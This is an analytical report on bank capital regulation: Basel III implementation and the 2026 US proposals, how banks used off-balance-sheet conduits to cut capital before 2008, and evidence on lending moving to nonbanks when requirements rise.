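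The Committee writes its standards for internationally active banks, and each country decides which other banks to include. The European Union applies them to nearly all its banks. The main US proposal would cover only the globally important banks and others with at least $700 billion of assets or $75 billion of cross-border activity, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). A US bank with $300 billion of assets would avoid the new requirement for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems. Most banks below these thresholds do little business abroad, so exempting them would probably distort international competition less than it might seem.

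The hardest differences to see come from the banks' own models, since two banks can follow identical rules and still report different ratios.

### How far banks' models disagree

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large international banks assessed the same set of governments, banks and companies as borrowers. Since the borrowers were identical, differences in the results had to come from the banks' methods. The banks largely ranked the borrowers in the same order but differed on how risky they were. As a result, a bank with a benchmark capital ratio of 10% could report anything from 8% to 12%, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

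A gap of two percentage points is about as large as the rise in the average capital ratio of the Group of Ten's major banks between 1988 and 1996. It does not show that banks were cheating, because the borrowers in the exercise seldom default and banks had little data to go on. In a wider sample of more than 100 banks, differences in what the banks owned explained up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights. The rest came from the practices of banks and their supervisors. Still, a bank gains from a low estimate of risk, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether that estimate reflects a safe portfolio or an optimistic model.

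### The output floor

In 2017 the Committee limited how much a bank can reduce its risk-weighted assets by using its own models. Under this output floor, the bank's total must be at least 72.5% of what it would be under the standardized approaches. The table shows three banks with identical assets.

| $ billion | Bank without models | Bank with cautious models | Bank with optimistic models |
|---|---|---|---|
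| Risk-weighted assets, standardized | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risk-weighted assets, own models | none | 80 | 55 |
| Output floor (72.5% of standardized) | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Risk-weighted assets that count | 100 | 80 | 72.5 |
| Capital needed at 8% | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Without the output floor, the third bank would need only $4.4 billion. Even with the floor, it needs 27.5% less than the bank without models. The floor applies only to the bank's total, so a bank may use a very low weight for one kind of asset if its other weights are high enough. This matters in the American dispute.

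### Peer assessments

Since 2012 the Basel Committee has checked national rules through peer assessments, described in its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for Jurisdictional Assessments* (2022). The country first assesses itself. A team of regulators from other countries then compares the national rules with the Basel text line by line and estimates how much each gap matters, normally using banks that together hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. A second team reviews the draft, and the full Committee approves and publishes the report. The possible grades are compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant and non-compliant.

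These assessments do not grade how a country uses the options that Basel allows. They also examine only the text of its rules, not how well its supervisors enforce them, so a country whose rules follow Basel faithfully but whose supervisors are lenient could get the top grade.

A bad grade also carries no penalty beyond embarrassment. In December 2014 the Committee graded the European Union materially non-compliant, partly because it exempted many derivatives contracts with companies, governments and pension funds from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption, including when it revised its rules in 2024. The assessments have some value, because a government that wants to depart quietly from the agreement must expect other regulators to find out and publish the fact. But they carry no threat like the one that pushed other countries to agree in 1987.

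### The US proposals of March 2026

The United States was late in adopting the 2017 agreement. A 2023 plan would have raised common equity requirements for the affected banks by 16%, but it failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's governors. A revised plan in 2024 would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9%. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led both attempts, and his successor, Michelle Bowman, led the next one.

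On March 19, 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued three proposals. One would apply the 2017 agreement to the largest banks, using a single calculation of risk-weighted assets in place of the present two. Another would lower many risk weights for other banks. The last, from the Federal Reserve alone, would change the surcharge on the eight globally important US banks. Federal Reserve staff estimated these changes in required common equity:

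| Banks | The three proposals | Including proposed stress-test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest banks | −2.4% | −4.8% |
| Other banks with at least $100 billion of assets | −3.0% | −5.2% |
| Smaller banks | −7.8% | no stress test |

These are percentages of the requirement, not percentage points of the capital ratio. For a bank that must hold common equity of 10% of its risk-weighted assets, a 4.8% cut lowers the requirement to about 9.5%. In the stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much a large bank would lose in a severe recession and uses the result to set an extra buffer for that bank.

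By Mayer Brown's breakdown, the proposal that applies Basel III would raise the largest banks' requirements by 1.4%, while the change to the surcharge would lower them by 3.8%. Basel III has its own method for the surcharge, but the United States also uses a second method that usually gives a higher result. US stress tests can also require a larger buffer than Basel's 2.5%. Most of the reduction therefore removes capital that the United States had required on top of the international minimum. Removing it may still be unwise, but it is different from going below the minimum.

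Some lower risk weights also follow Basel. For a typical home mortgage worth between 60 and 80% of the property's value, the weight would fall from 50% to Basel's figure of 30% at the largest banks, and to 35% at others. With a capital requirement of 8%, the largest banks would need $2.4 million of capital for $100 million of such loans instead of $4 million, although they would also face the new charge for operational risk.

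The proposals would make the definition of capital stricter in one way and looser in another. Banks with at least $100 billion of assets would have to start subtracting from capital most unrealized losses on bonds they might sell, over a five-year transition. But banks would no longer deduct large holdings of mortgage servicing rights, which entitle them to fees for collecting payments on mortgages. Each dollar of these rights above a certain threshold now uses up a dollar of capital. Under the proposed risk weight of 250%, it would require 20 cents at the 8% minimum. Basel III also calls for a deduction, so this change would put the United States below the international standard.

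Staff put the total reduction, including an earlier cut to the leverage requirement, at about $117 billion, or slightly less than 6% of the banking system's tier 1 capital. They expected the chance of bank failures to rise by an "immaterial amount" and said requirements would probably stay at least as strict as before the pandemic.

The board voted 6–1 to publish the proposals, with Barr against. It made the stress-test changes final on September 30, again by 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The 4.8% estimate includes those changes as first proposed, so the final effect may differ. On December 1 Bowman told Congress that the capital rules would be final shortly, according to *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026). The board then scheduled its vote for December 10. The vote was still upcoming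 on December 6, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that cites the official notice.

### Whether the proposals weaken Basel III

In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), Barr supports adopting Basel III but counts more than 20 material places where the proposals are looser than the agreement. His main example is market risk, the risk that a bank's trading positions lose value when prices move. Banks could still use their own models for this risk, but the output floor would not apply, and the standardized result would instead act as a cap. If the standardized approach gave a bank $15 billion of risk-weighted assets for trading, the bank would count $8 billion if its model gave $8 billion, but only $15 billion if its model gave $20 billion.

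The missing output floor would probably make little difference to American banks themselves. The proposals ban internal models for credit risk, so most of a bank's risk-weighted assets would be standardized anyway. Suppose the bank above has a standardized total of $100 billion, including the $15 billion for trading. Even if its models reduced the trading part to zero, its total would be $85 billion, above the output floor of $72.5 billion. The output floor could bind only if trading made up more than 27.5% of the standardized total. The cap is a more practical concern, because it spares a bank a higher capital requirement whenever the bank's own model produces a higher estimate of risk than the regulators' formula.

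Barr's worry about other countries is harder to dismiss. He fears a “race to the bottom”, in which each country loosens its rules because another has. Many European banks do use models for credit risk, and the output floor constrains them much more than it constrains American banks. If the United States rejects the floor, European governments will find it harder to refuse when their own banks ask them to drop it too.

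In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Bowman (2026) calls the departures modest and says regulators should ask whether a requirement fits the risk, not whether it matches an international text. Bowman also argues that excessive requirements push lending out of banks. Bowman considers the ban on internal credit models the most significant departure, one that makes requirements higher for American banks than for their foreign rivals. Cecily Boggs of the Federal Reserve's staff told the board that, after all adjustments, the proposal still set higher requirements overall than the Basel standards.

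Boggs gave no figure, but the claim is plausible. Basel would let a bank use its models to reduce its total by as much as 27.5%, whereas an American bank would have to use standardized weights for all its loans. One departure of that size could outweigh 20 smaller ones. A bank that mostly lends would be affected more by the stricter credit rules, while a bank that trades heavily would gain more from the looser market rules.

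Even the effect on trading depends on which risks are counted. Staff found that the proposals and the stress-test changes would together reduce requirements for market risk alone by about 6%, but would moderately increase requirements once derivatives and the operational risk from trading were included. Some of Barr's departures would not change current US rules. Basel III's formula for securitizations, which are securities backed by pools of loans, allows a favorable setting only for those that meet certain standards of structure and transparency. The proposals would give that setting to all securitizations, but Mayer Brown points out that US rules already do.

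The argument over the surcharge raises a similar measurement problem. The surcharge depends partly on how much a bank relies on short-term wholesale funding, which is money that large investors can withdraw quickly. This funding accounts for about 30% of the banks' scores under the American method, and the proposal would reduce that to the 20% the Federal Reserve originally intended. Barr objects that the problem is bigger if banks rely on such funding more than regulators expected. Between 2016 and 2024, the funding grew from about 30% to 40% of their risk-weighted assets. Staff replied that it had stayed near 20% of total assets.

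Both figures can be right, because banks bought many low-risk assets during the pandemic, and these raise total assets but barely raise risk-weighted assets. How fast the investors would leave in a crisis matters more. When Vice Chair Philip Jefferson asked about this, staff said their economic analysis had not covered it.

Bowman and the staff seem to have the stronger argument about the overall level of capital for credit risk, but Barr is more persuasive about trading and the example the United States would set.

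### Delays in Europe and Britain

Other countries had begun to wait for the United States well before March 2026. The European Union had planned to apply the new Basel rules for trading books in January 2025, but the European Commission postponed them by a year in 2024 and by another year in June 2025, to January 2027. It did not want European banks to face the rules before their American competitors. In January 2025 the Bank of England's regulatory arm postponed Britain's version of the whole 2017 package to January 2027, saying it wanted more clarity about American plans. It later gave banks until January 2028 to comply with the part on market-risk models.

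These delays are the best evidence for Barr's concern. In 1987 the importance of the American market pulled other countries toward a stricter rule, and from 2024 American hesitation held them back. But a delay is less serious than a permanent cut, and Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*, a consultancy's guide for international banks, notes that neither Europe nor Britain has followed the United States in dropping the output floor for market risk.

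Britain has also eased its requirements for its own reasons. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the banking system's tier 1 capital requirements from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. It cited better risk measurement and the reduced importance of some banks to the financial system. The new benchmark is still far above the Basel minimum, so the change did not breach the agreement.

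## How banks moved risk off their balance sheets before 2008

A bank can also lower its capital requirement without any government changing the rules. Before 2008, many large banks did so by placing loans and securities in conduits while promising to repay the conduits' lenders if the conduits could not. The conduits' short-term debt reached about $1.3 trillion in July 2007. When investors stopped renewing it that August, the banks had to keep their promises and bore nearly all the losses.

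### How a conduit worked

Suppose a bank has $100 million of four-year loans to companies. It sets up a conduit with almost no capital and sells it the loans. The conduit pays for them by issuing asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on its assets. Most of this paper falls due within 30 days, so the conduit must keep selling new paper to repay the old. The main buyers are money market funds, which invest people's cash in safe short-term debt.

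The funds would not lend to a company with so little capital without support, so the bank promises to lend to the conduit, or to buy its assets, if the conduit cannot sell new commercial paper. This promise, called a liquidity guarantee, lets the conduit borrow at close to the overnight rate between banks. The bank earns a fee or keeps the conduit's profit.

Many conduits bought loans and unpaid invoices from the bank's customers, so the assets never appeared on the bank's balance sheet. Others bought securities backed by other lenders' mortgages. *Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?* (Acharya and Schnabl, 2010) describes Ormond Quay, a conduit that the German regional bank Sachsen Landesbank set up in 2004. By July 2007 it held $11.4 billion of assets. These were mostly mortgage securities, and all were rated AAA by at least one agency. Its equity was only about $36 million, so a fall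 of a third of 1% in the value of its assets would have wiped out that equity.

### Why the promise needed so little capital

Under the 1988 Accord, a bank multiplied the amount it had promised by a conversion factor and then applied the usual risk weight. The factor was 100% for a guarantee that replaced a loan, 50% for a lending commitment longer than a year, and zero for a shorter commitment. The Basel Committee used a commitment's length as a rough proxy for its risk and justified the zero on "de minimis grounds", meaning the risk was too small to matter.

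That is reasonable for an ordinary credit line, which a company may never use and the bank can decline to renew if the company weakens. But a conduit was likely to need its line just when investors began to doubt its assets. The bank could also write the line for 364 days and renew it every year for as long as the loans lasted.

Regulators treated a liquidity guarantee as protection against delay rather than bad loans, because the bank did not have to pay if the conduit's assets were already in default. Banks defined default so that this exception almost never applied. Rated assets usually counted as in default only once their rating fell below investment grade, and unrated assets only once late payments passed a set level (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, *Securitization without risk transfer*, 2013). Both measures moved slowly, while the conduit's commercial paper fell due within weeks, so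 investors who saw trouble coming could refuse to renew it and collect the full amount from the bank before the assets formally defaulted.

American regulators had a chance to change this after the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in similar vehicles. New accounting rules in 2003 required banks to bring many conduits back onto their balance sheets, which would normally have meant holding capital against all the conduits' assets. The regulators instead let banks exclude those assets from their risk-weighted assets and proposed a 20% conversion factor for the short-term credit lines.

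Seven of those who commented thought 20% too high, and one warned that it would put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign banks and nonbank lenders. The regulators settled on 10%, which they said was also closer to the capital that banks chose to keep for these lines. The Federal Reserve (2004) and three other agencies announced the final rule on July 20, and it took effect on September 30. With a risk weight of 100% and the 8% minimum, the results were:

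| How the bank finances $100 million of corporate loans | Conversion factor | Capital needed, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | none | 8.0 |
| Conduit with a full credit guarantee | 100% | 8.0 |
| Conduit with a credit line of more than a year | 50% | 4.0 |
| Conduit with a credit line of up to a year, before September 30, 2004 | 0% | 0 |
| Conduit with a credit line of up to a year, from September 30, 2004 | 10% | 0.8 |

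The zero slightly overstates the saving, because most conduits also had a full guarantee on 5 to 10% of their assets, which would require $0.4 million to $0.8 million of capital.

The regulators understood that the lines carried credit risk. In the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), they noted that even with a short line, a bank might have to buy a conduit's assets at the first sign of deterioration, but they judged the risk much lower than on longer lines. They also refused to exempt conduits from the leverage ratio, which should have limited how far banks could use them.

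But banks found a way around the leverage ratio. Accounting rules let a bank keep a conduit off its balance sheet if another investor took on the conduit's expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the resulting loss. If $100 million of assets had a 0.2% chance of defaulting and would then lose half their value, the expected loss would be 0.1%, or $100,000. The bank could sell notes that absorbed the first $100,000 of losses and keep the risk of any further losses. Citibank restructured conduits with about $93 billion of paper this way, leaving less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

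### Selling good loans and keeping the risk

Jackson and colleagues had already described conduits in 1999, among several techniques. David Jones, a member of their working group, described the same techniques in a 2000 article. All of them exploit the gap between the capital regulators require for a loan and the capital the bank thinks it needs. Regulators required 8% for every corporate loan, so a bank that thought a strong borrower's loan needed only 2% and a weak borrower's needed 12% had reason to move the strong borrower's loan elsewhere and keep the other.

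Securitization lets a bank do this without giving up the profit on the good loan. The bank sells a pool of loans to a separate vehicle, which pays for them by issuing securities to investors. To get a high rating for the securities, the bank agrees to absorb the first losses. On a pool of good loans, covering losses up to 4% of the pool could be enough to make the securities investment grade, because losses rarely exceeded that.

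US regulators at the time required a dollar of capital for each dollar of first losses that a bank kept on loans it had sold. A bank that sold a $100 million pool of loans but kept the first $4 million of losses therefore needed $4 million of capital instead of $8 million. If an off-balance-sheet vehicle made the loans itself and the bank never owned them, the bank needed only 8% of the $4 million, or $320,000, even though it bore much the same losses either way.

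Jackson and colleagues show the effect on a bank that starts with $200 million of loans and $24 million of capital:

| What the bank does | Who bears most of the likely losses on the loans outside the bank | Reported capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all its loans | none outside | 12.0% |
| Sells $40 million of loans outright | Investors | 15.0% |
| Sells $42 million of loans but covers the first $2 million of losses | The bank | 13.9% |
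| Has a vehicle make $42 million of loans and covers the first $2 million of losses | The bank | 15.0% |

The bank's capital ratio rises to 15% whether it sells the loans outright or has an off-balance-sheet vehicle make them. An outright sale removes the risk from the bank, so the higher ratio reflects a safer bank. If the vehicle makes the loans, the bank still bears the risk, but the ratio no longer reflects it. A supervisor who looked only at the ratio could not distinguish between the two banks.

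Banks could also reduce the capital they had to hold by changing a loan's length or form. A 13-month loan to a bank outside the OECD had a risk weight of 100%, but an 11-month loan had a weight of 20%, which cut the capital required on $100 million from $8 million to $1.6 million. Banks did make shorter loans to banks in non-OECD countries than to banks in OECD countries with the same credit rating. From 1997, a bank could also replace a three-month loan to a top-rated company with the company's own commercial paper, held for trading. This cut the capital required for default risk on $100 million from $8 million to $250,000.

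By March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of asset-backed securities and conduit paper outstanding, not counting mortgages. This equaled about a quarter of their loans on average and close to half at several. Jackson and colleagues caution that banks also securitized loans to borrow more cheaply and from a wider range of investors, and the totals do not separate these motives. But they warn that securitization was beginning to make the capital ratio meaningless for some banks.

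### Which banks used conduits

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez used reports from the rating agency Moody's to build a nearly complete list of conduits. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding, and those sponsored by commercial banks had issued about three quarters of it. Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion, slightly more than the bank's entire tier 1 capital. ABN Amro's had issued $69 billion, more than twice its tier 1 capital. Liquidity guarantees covered 61% of the paper and full credit guarantees only 13%.

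They then studied 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion of assets from 2000 to 2006. They measured each bank's exposure as the paper covered by its liquidity guarantees, divided by its equity. Exposure averaged 25%. Banks with less equity relative to total assets used conduits more. After controlling for size, profitability and fixed differences between banks, a 2.6 percentage point increase in the ratio of equity to assets was associated with a decrease in exposure of about 10 percentage points.

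The regulatory capital ratio, by contrast, did not reliably predict exposure. Acharya and colleagues argue that this is to be expected if banks use conduits to protect that ratio. Moving assets into conduits takes them out of the calculation, so a bank can have a healthy regulatory ratio even when its equity is low compared with everything it owns.

The result fits regulatory arbitrage, but both measures include equity, so a bank that loses equity will show a lower ratio of equity to assets and a higher exposure even if its conduits issue no more paper. Acharya and colleagues repeated the test on paper with full credit guarantees, which saved no capital, and found no significant link. This supports their case only weakly, because large banks gave few such guarantees and the estimates are imprecise.

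### The run of August 2007

The run began on August 9, 2007, when BNP Paribas, a French bank, stopped investors from taking money out of three of its funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Investors in conduit paper began to worry about what the conduits owned. Within a day, the interest they demanded on overnight paper rose from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points above the federal funds rate, and many refused to renew at all. The market for conduit paper had doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, but by December it had shrunk to $833 billion.

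If the assets of a $100 million conduit are now worth $90 million, the bank must still pay investors $100 million for them, so it loses $10 million. The American rule had required the bank to hold $0.8 million of capital against the conduit. Even the full 8% requirement, or $8 million, would not have covered the loss.

What investors recovered depended on the guarantee. Acharya and colleagues followed the paper outstanding in July 2007 until the end of 2008:

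| Guarantee | Share of paper that defaulted |
|---|---|
| Full credit guarantee | 0% |
| Liquidity guarantee | 0% |
| Conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 7.4% |
| Conduit also issued longer-term debt without a guarantee | 16.6% |
| All paper | 2.5% |

Investors seem to have understood the differences between the guarantees. From August 2007, the amount of paper under the two weaker kinds fell by about half relative to paper under liquidity guarantees. Liquidity guarantees and full credit guarantees showed no measurable difference in this respect, although regulators had required banks to hold at least ten times as much capital against full credit guarantees.

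Nobody has published the conduits' losses. Assuming their assets lost 5 to 15% of their value, the sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors only $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion, though State Street later reported a loss equivalent to about 23% on its conduits. Bank shares provide separate evidence. In the three days around August 9, shares in a bank whose conduit paper equaled its equity returned about 1.1 percentage points less than shares in a similar bank with no conduits. In the seven months before August, exposure to conduits had no reliable effect on share prices.

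The danger was concentrated in a few banks. If banks had been required to hold capital equal to 8% of their conduits' assets, the 30 largest sponsors would have needed $69 billion, or 6% of their capital. Sachsen Landesbank would have needed 80% of its capital. It could not meet its commitments to its conduits, and on August 17, 2007, it became one of the first banks to need a rescue.

If the banks had really transferred the risk, investors would have taken the losses and the banks would have come through largely unharmed. The losses could still have hurt the economy, but supervisors would have been right about the banks. Some cases fall in between, such as a bank loan to a private credit fund whose investors absorb the first losses.

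### How much the capital rules explain

The best evidence that capital rules mattered is that commercial banks mostly used liquidity guarantees rather than full credit guarantees. Investors treated the two alike, so demand for safe paper cannot explain the choice, but the lower capital requirements for liquidity guarantees can. Firms under other kinds of capital regulation used full credit guarantees more often.

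The timing also fits, though less neatly. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started again in late 2004, after the regulators had settled the capital treatment. Liquidity-guaranteed paper from commercial banks then grew from $500 billion to $900 billion by July 2007, while paper from other sponsors did not grow similarly. The 2004 rule raised the charge from zero to 10%, so the end of the threat of a full charge must have encouraged banks, rather than a lower requirement. Mortgage lending also grew rapidly in these years, which would have given conduits more to buy under any rule.

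The available figures suggest that conduits would have been unprofitable if banks had been required to hold full capital against their assets. Acharya and colleagues assume that equity costs a bank 5 percentage points more than debt, so holding 8% capital against conduit assets would cost 0.40% of those assets a year. Few banks reported their conduit fees separately, and two that did, Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon, earned only about 0.10%. Even if only the tax cost of equity counts, the estimate by Kashyap and colleagues implies a cost of roughly 0.20%, twice the fee.

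But this calculation assumes a risk weight of 100%, which suits corporate loans better than the AAA-rated securities that many of the largest conduits owned. Basel II's standardized approach gave such securities a weight of 20%, so a bank would need capital of 1.6%, at a cost of 0.08% a year, which the fee would cover. Requiring the same capital for assets in conduits as for assets on balance sheets would therefore have discouraged banks from moving ordinary loans into conduits, but might not have stopped banks from buying highly rated mortgage securities.

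The rating agencies share responsibility for that. Money market funds could buy only highly rated paper, and Moody's gave Ormond Quay's paper its top short-term rating because Sachsen Landesbank guaranteed it. Moody's considered that guarantee sufficient partly because the state still guaranteed the bank itself. High ratings on the mortgage securities also made the bank's guarantee look unlikely to cost it much.

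Conduits also depended on investors' demand for safe assets. In early 2007 the market for conduit paper was larger than the market for US Treasury bills. Major sponsors included banks in countries that were borrowing from abroad, such as the United States and Britain, and in countries that were lending abroad, such as Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Acharya and Schnabl found no correlation between a country's trade and income balance with the rest of the world and the amount of paper its banks sponsored. One would expect conduits mainly in the borrowing countries if, as some economists argue, the demand came from countries such as China that exported more than they imported and invested the proceeds in safe American assets.

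National capital rules better predict where banks sponsored conduits. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored none. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed from others in ways unrelated to this rule. Still, it is hard to explain the lack of conduits by demand alone, since the same American money market funds could have bought paper from Spanish conduits.

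In a discussion paper, Acharya and colleagues called regulatory arbitrage the main motive for conduits, but in the published version they called it an important one. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Capital rules explain why banks used conduits with short-term credit lines, and probably much of the market's size, but they explain less about why banks wanted so many mortgage securities.

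The Spanish rule kept Spain's own banks from guaranteeing conduits, but it could not keep Spanish loans out of foreign banks' conduits. In July 2007, loans made in Spain backed 8.4% of the assets of Ormond Quay, a German bank's conduit. Later changes to accounting standards and the Basel rules closed much of the gap in other countries.

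## How lending moves to nonbanks when bank requirements rise

A bank that guarantees a conduit moves loans off its balance sheet but keeps their risk. Lending leaves banks more completely when a bank sells a loan or declines to make one and a nonbank takes over. The best studies find that higher capital requirements cause some of this shift. The amount varies greatly between markets, and some of the business goes to other banks.

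Private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it to companies, do not fit the usual account of leakage. They have far more capital relative to their assets than banks do, so they cannot have grown simply by holding less of it. But banks supply much of the money these funds lend, and capital rules help make lending to the funds attractive to banks.

### What the size of the nonbank sector can show

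The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 governments, measures the nonbank sector every year. Its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025) covers 29 jurisdictions that produce over 90% of the world's output. Nonbanks there held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of all financial assets. Their assets grew by 9.4% that year, twice as fast as bank assets.

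These totals are poor evidence of leakage because they include pension funds, insurers and funds that own shares, many of which never competed with banks for loans. The FSB's narrower measure covers only activities with bank-like risks, such as relying on money that investors can withdraw quickly. That measure grew by 12% to $76.3 trillion, or 15.4% of all financial assets, according to Investment Executive's *Shadow banks outrunning banks’ growth*.

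Even the narrower measure can grow when no lending has moved from banks to nonbanks. If bond prices rise by 10%, a bond fund's assets grow by 10% without the fund lending any more. The FSB lists rising asset prices among the reasons for the sector's growth in 2024. The nonbank share of all financial assets was also about the same as before the pandemic. Lending can also shift for reasons unrelated to capital rules, such as an online lender approving mortgages faster than a bank.

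A study of leakage therefore needs a change in requirements that affects some banks or loans more than others. Suppose two banks each own $20 million of the same loan, and a new rule raises the requirement for only one of them. If only that bank sells its share, the borrower's prospects cannot explain the difference, because both banks lent to the same borrower.

### Which loans banks sell when they are short of capital

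Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) make this kind of comparison in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, using a confidential register of US syndicated loans (large loans shared by several lenders). The register records who owned each part of a loan every year from 1993 to 2014, so they could see which banks sold and who replaced them.

Banks with less capital sold more of their loans, but the average effect was small. Between 2002 and 2014, a capital ratio one percentage point lower made a bank about 0.16 percentage points more likely to sell some of its share of a given loan in the following year. The increase was 0.5 percentage points for loans that bank examiners had criticized as weak. Banks reduced their share of a loan in 37% of cases across the register, so most sales had other causes.

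A bank that is short of capital may differ from its rivals in other ways that lead it to sell loans. Irani and colleagues therefore also studied what happened after June 2012, when US regulators proposed a version of Basel III that was harsher than banks had expected, especially on mortgage servicing rights. These rights would count for at most 10% of a bank's common equity, down from 50%. Collecting mortgage payments has little to do with the quality of a bank's corporate loans, so any extra sales of those loans were probably a response to the rule.

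Over the next three months, banks with large holdings of these rights were 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points more likely than other banks to sell part of a given corporate loan, a large difference given that the average bank sold in only 2.5% of cases. Nonbanks' share of a loan rose by 0.6 percentage points more if one of the lenders was such a bank.

From another estimate, Irani and colleagues conclude that a one-point increase in the capital requirement raised the nonbank share by 9.5 points. But the coefficient they report is 0.095, with both quantities measured as fractions, which implies a rise of about 0.1 points. The smaller figure also fits better with the 0.6 points above.

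Whether a loan moved from a bank to a nonbank depended heavily on the type of loan. When a US bank sold its entire share of a term loan, which the borrower receives in full at the start, the buyer was a nonbank about two thirds of the time. The most common buyers were collateralized loan obligations, vehicles that buy pools of corporate loans and issue securities against them. When a bank sold its share of a credit line, which the borrower can draw on when it needs cash, the buyer was another bank about 92% of the time.

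Nonbanks' share of syndicated term loans rose from about 20% in 1993 to 70% in 2014. Capital rules probably explain only a modest part of that rise. Across the register, a fall of 2.1 percentage points in the lending banks' average capital ratio was associated with a nonbank share 3.25 points higher, which is small compared with the overall rise of about 50 points. The share also grew fastest between 2002 and 2006, well before Basel III.

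### When only some banks face a higher requirement

In October 2011, during Europe's sovereign debt crisis, the European Banking Authority told 71 banks, 13 of them German, to raise their core capital from 5% to 9% of risk-weighted assets within eight months. The order is a good test of how capital requirements affect lending because the authority chose banks by size and the banks did not expect it. *Effects of Bank Capital Requirements on Lending by Banks and Non-Bank Financial Institutions* (Bednarek, Briukhova and colleagues, 2025) studies the German banks using a register of all credit above €1.5 million.

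In a 2023 draft of the study, Bednarek and colleagues report that nonbanks' lending to existing borrowers grew by 2.2 percentage points a quarter more than lending by the thirteen banks, compared with the period before the order. Lending by other German banks grew by 1.6 points more. The nonbank figure is higher, but the other banks were much larger lenders to begin with:

| Lender | Share of lending to companies before the order | Extra growth per quarter | Share × extra growth |
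|---|---|---|---|
| German banks outside the order | 52.2% | 1.6 points | 0.84 |
| Nonbanks | 9.6% | 2.2 points | 0.21 |

On this rough calculation, other banks gained about four times as much business as nonbanks. The true ratio could be quite different, because the growth rates are averages over lenders of very different sizes, but other banks almost certainly gained more in total. When a requirement covers only some banks, the business they lose seems to move mainly to other banks.

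Insurers and factoring companies, which buy firms' unpaid invoices, expanded relative to the thirteen banks, but leasing companies did not. Nonbanks made gains with moderate- and high-risk borrowers but no significant gains with the safest ones. One would expect this if the banks gave up the loans that required the most capital. Most of the nonbanks had no risk-based capital requirements.

### When the requirement covers every bank

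South Korea's version of Basel III applied to the whole banking sector, so borrowers could not avoid it by changing banks. Between 2013 and 2019, minimum tier 1 capital rose from 4% to 8.5% of risk-weighted assets, with an extra percentage point for the most important banks. *Capital Regulation and Shadow Finance* (Lee, Lee and Paluszynski, 2024) tracks the borrowing of 2,204 listed Korean companies over these years. Bank credit to the companies fell by 25%, and credit from nonbanks, mostly insurers and investment funds, rose by a similar percentage.

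Part of this could be coincidence, so Lee and colleagues used differences in when and by how much each bank's requirement rose. A requirement that was 1% higher, such as 8.08% instead of 8%, reduced the growth of a bank's credit to a given company by 0.14 percentage points. They also estimated that when a company's bank credit fell by 1%, its nonbank credit rose by 1.3%.

The two percentages apply to different amounts, so nonbanks did not necessarily replace all the lost credit. A company with 80 billion won of bank credit and 20 billion won of nonbank credit would lose 0.8 billion and gain only 0.26 billion. Likewise, a 25% fall in bank credit equals a 25% rise in nonbank credit only if banks and nonbanks were lending the same amount to begin with.

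Lee and colleagues built a model of the Korean economy to estimate how much of the nonbank growth the reform caused. In the model, banks respond to the higher requirement by lending less and taking fewer deposits. Loan rates rise relative to deposit rates, so companies with spare cash earn more by lending it than by leaving it in a bank. They estimate that Basel III caused about three quarters of the growth in nonbank lending. The actual gap between loan and deposit rates also widened by about as much as the model predicts.

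The figure of three quarters is less certain than the finding that banks lent less. It depends on how easily nonbanks can enter the business in the model, and the data leave out unlisted companies and state-owned banks. Korea's experience still suggests that leakage to nonbanks is greater when borrowers cannot borrow from a bank with a lower requirement.

Evidence from US mortgages is similar, though it concerns more than capital requirements. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) report that nonbanks' share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They compared areas where banks were more and less exposed to four changes: higher capital requirements, the new treatment of mortgage servicing rights, lawsuits over past mortgages, and a change of supervisor for some lenders. Banks pulled back more where these burdens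 were heavier, and nonbanks filled part of the gap.

In a 2017 version of their paper, Buchak and colleagues used a model to attribute roughly 60% of the nonbanks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. Capital requirements accounted for only part of the 60%. Online lenders also charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, apparently because customers valued the convenience, so lower regulatory costs were not their only advantage. In a later paper on the mortgage market, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues find that disruptions in the market where lenders resell their loans affect lending much more than changes in capital requirements do.

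Nonbanks' share of mortgage lending also does not measure how much risk they hold, because a lender that sells a mortgage a few weeks after making it does not bear the risk that the borrower defaults years later. The mortgage figures count loans by who made them, unlike the corporate loan register, which records who owned them.

### What happened to borrowers

Nonbanks did not replace all the credit that banks withdrew. In Germany, growth in total borrowing fell significantly for companies that had relied heavily on the thirteen banks, though less so for those with good credit. An existing relationship with a nonbank did not make the lost credit easier to replace.

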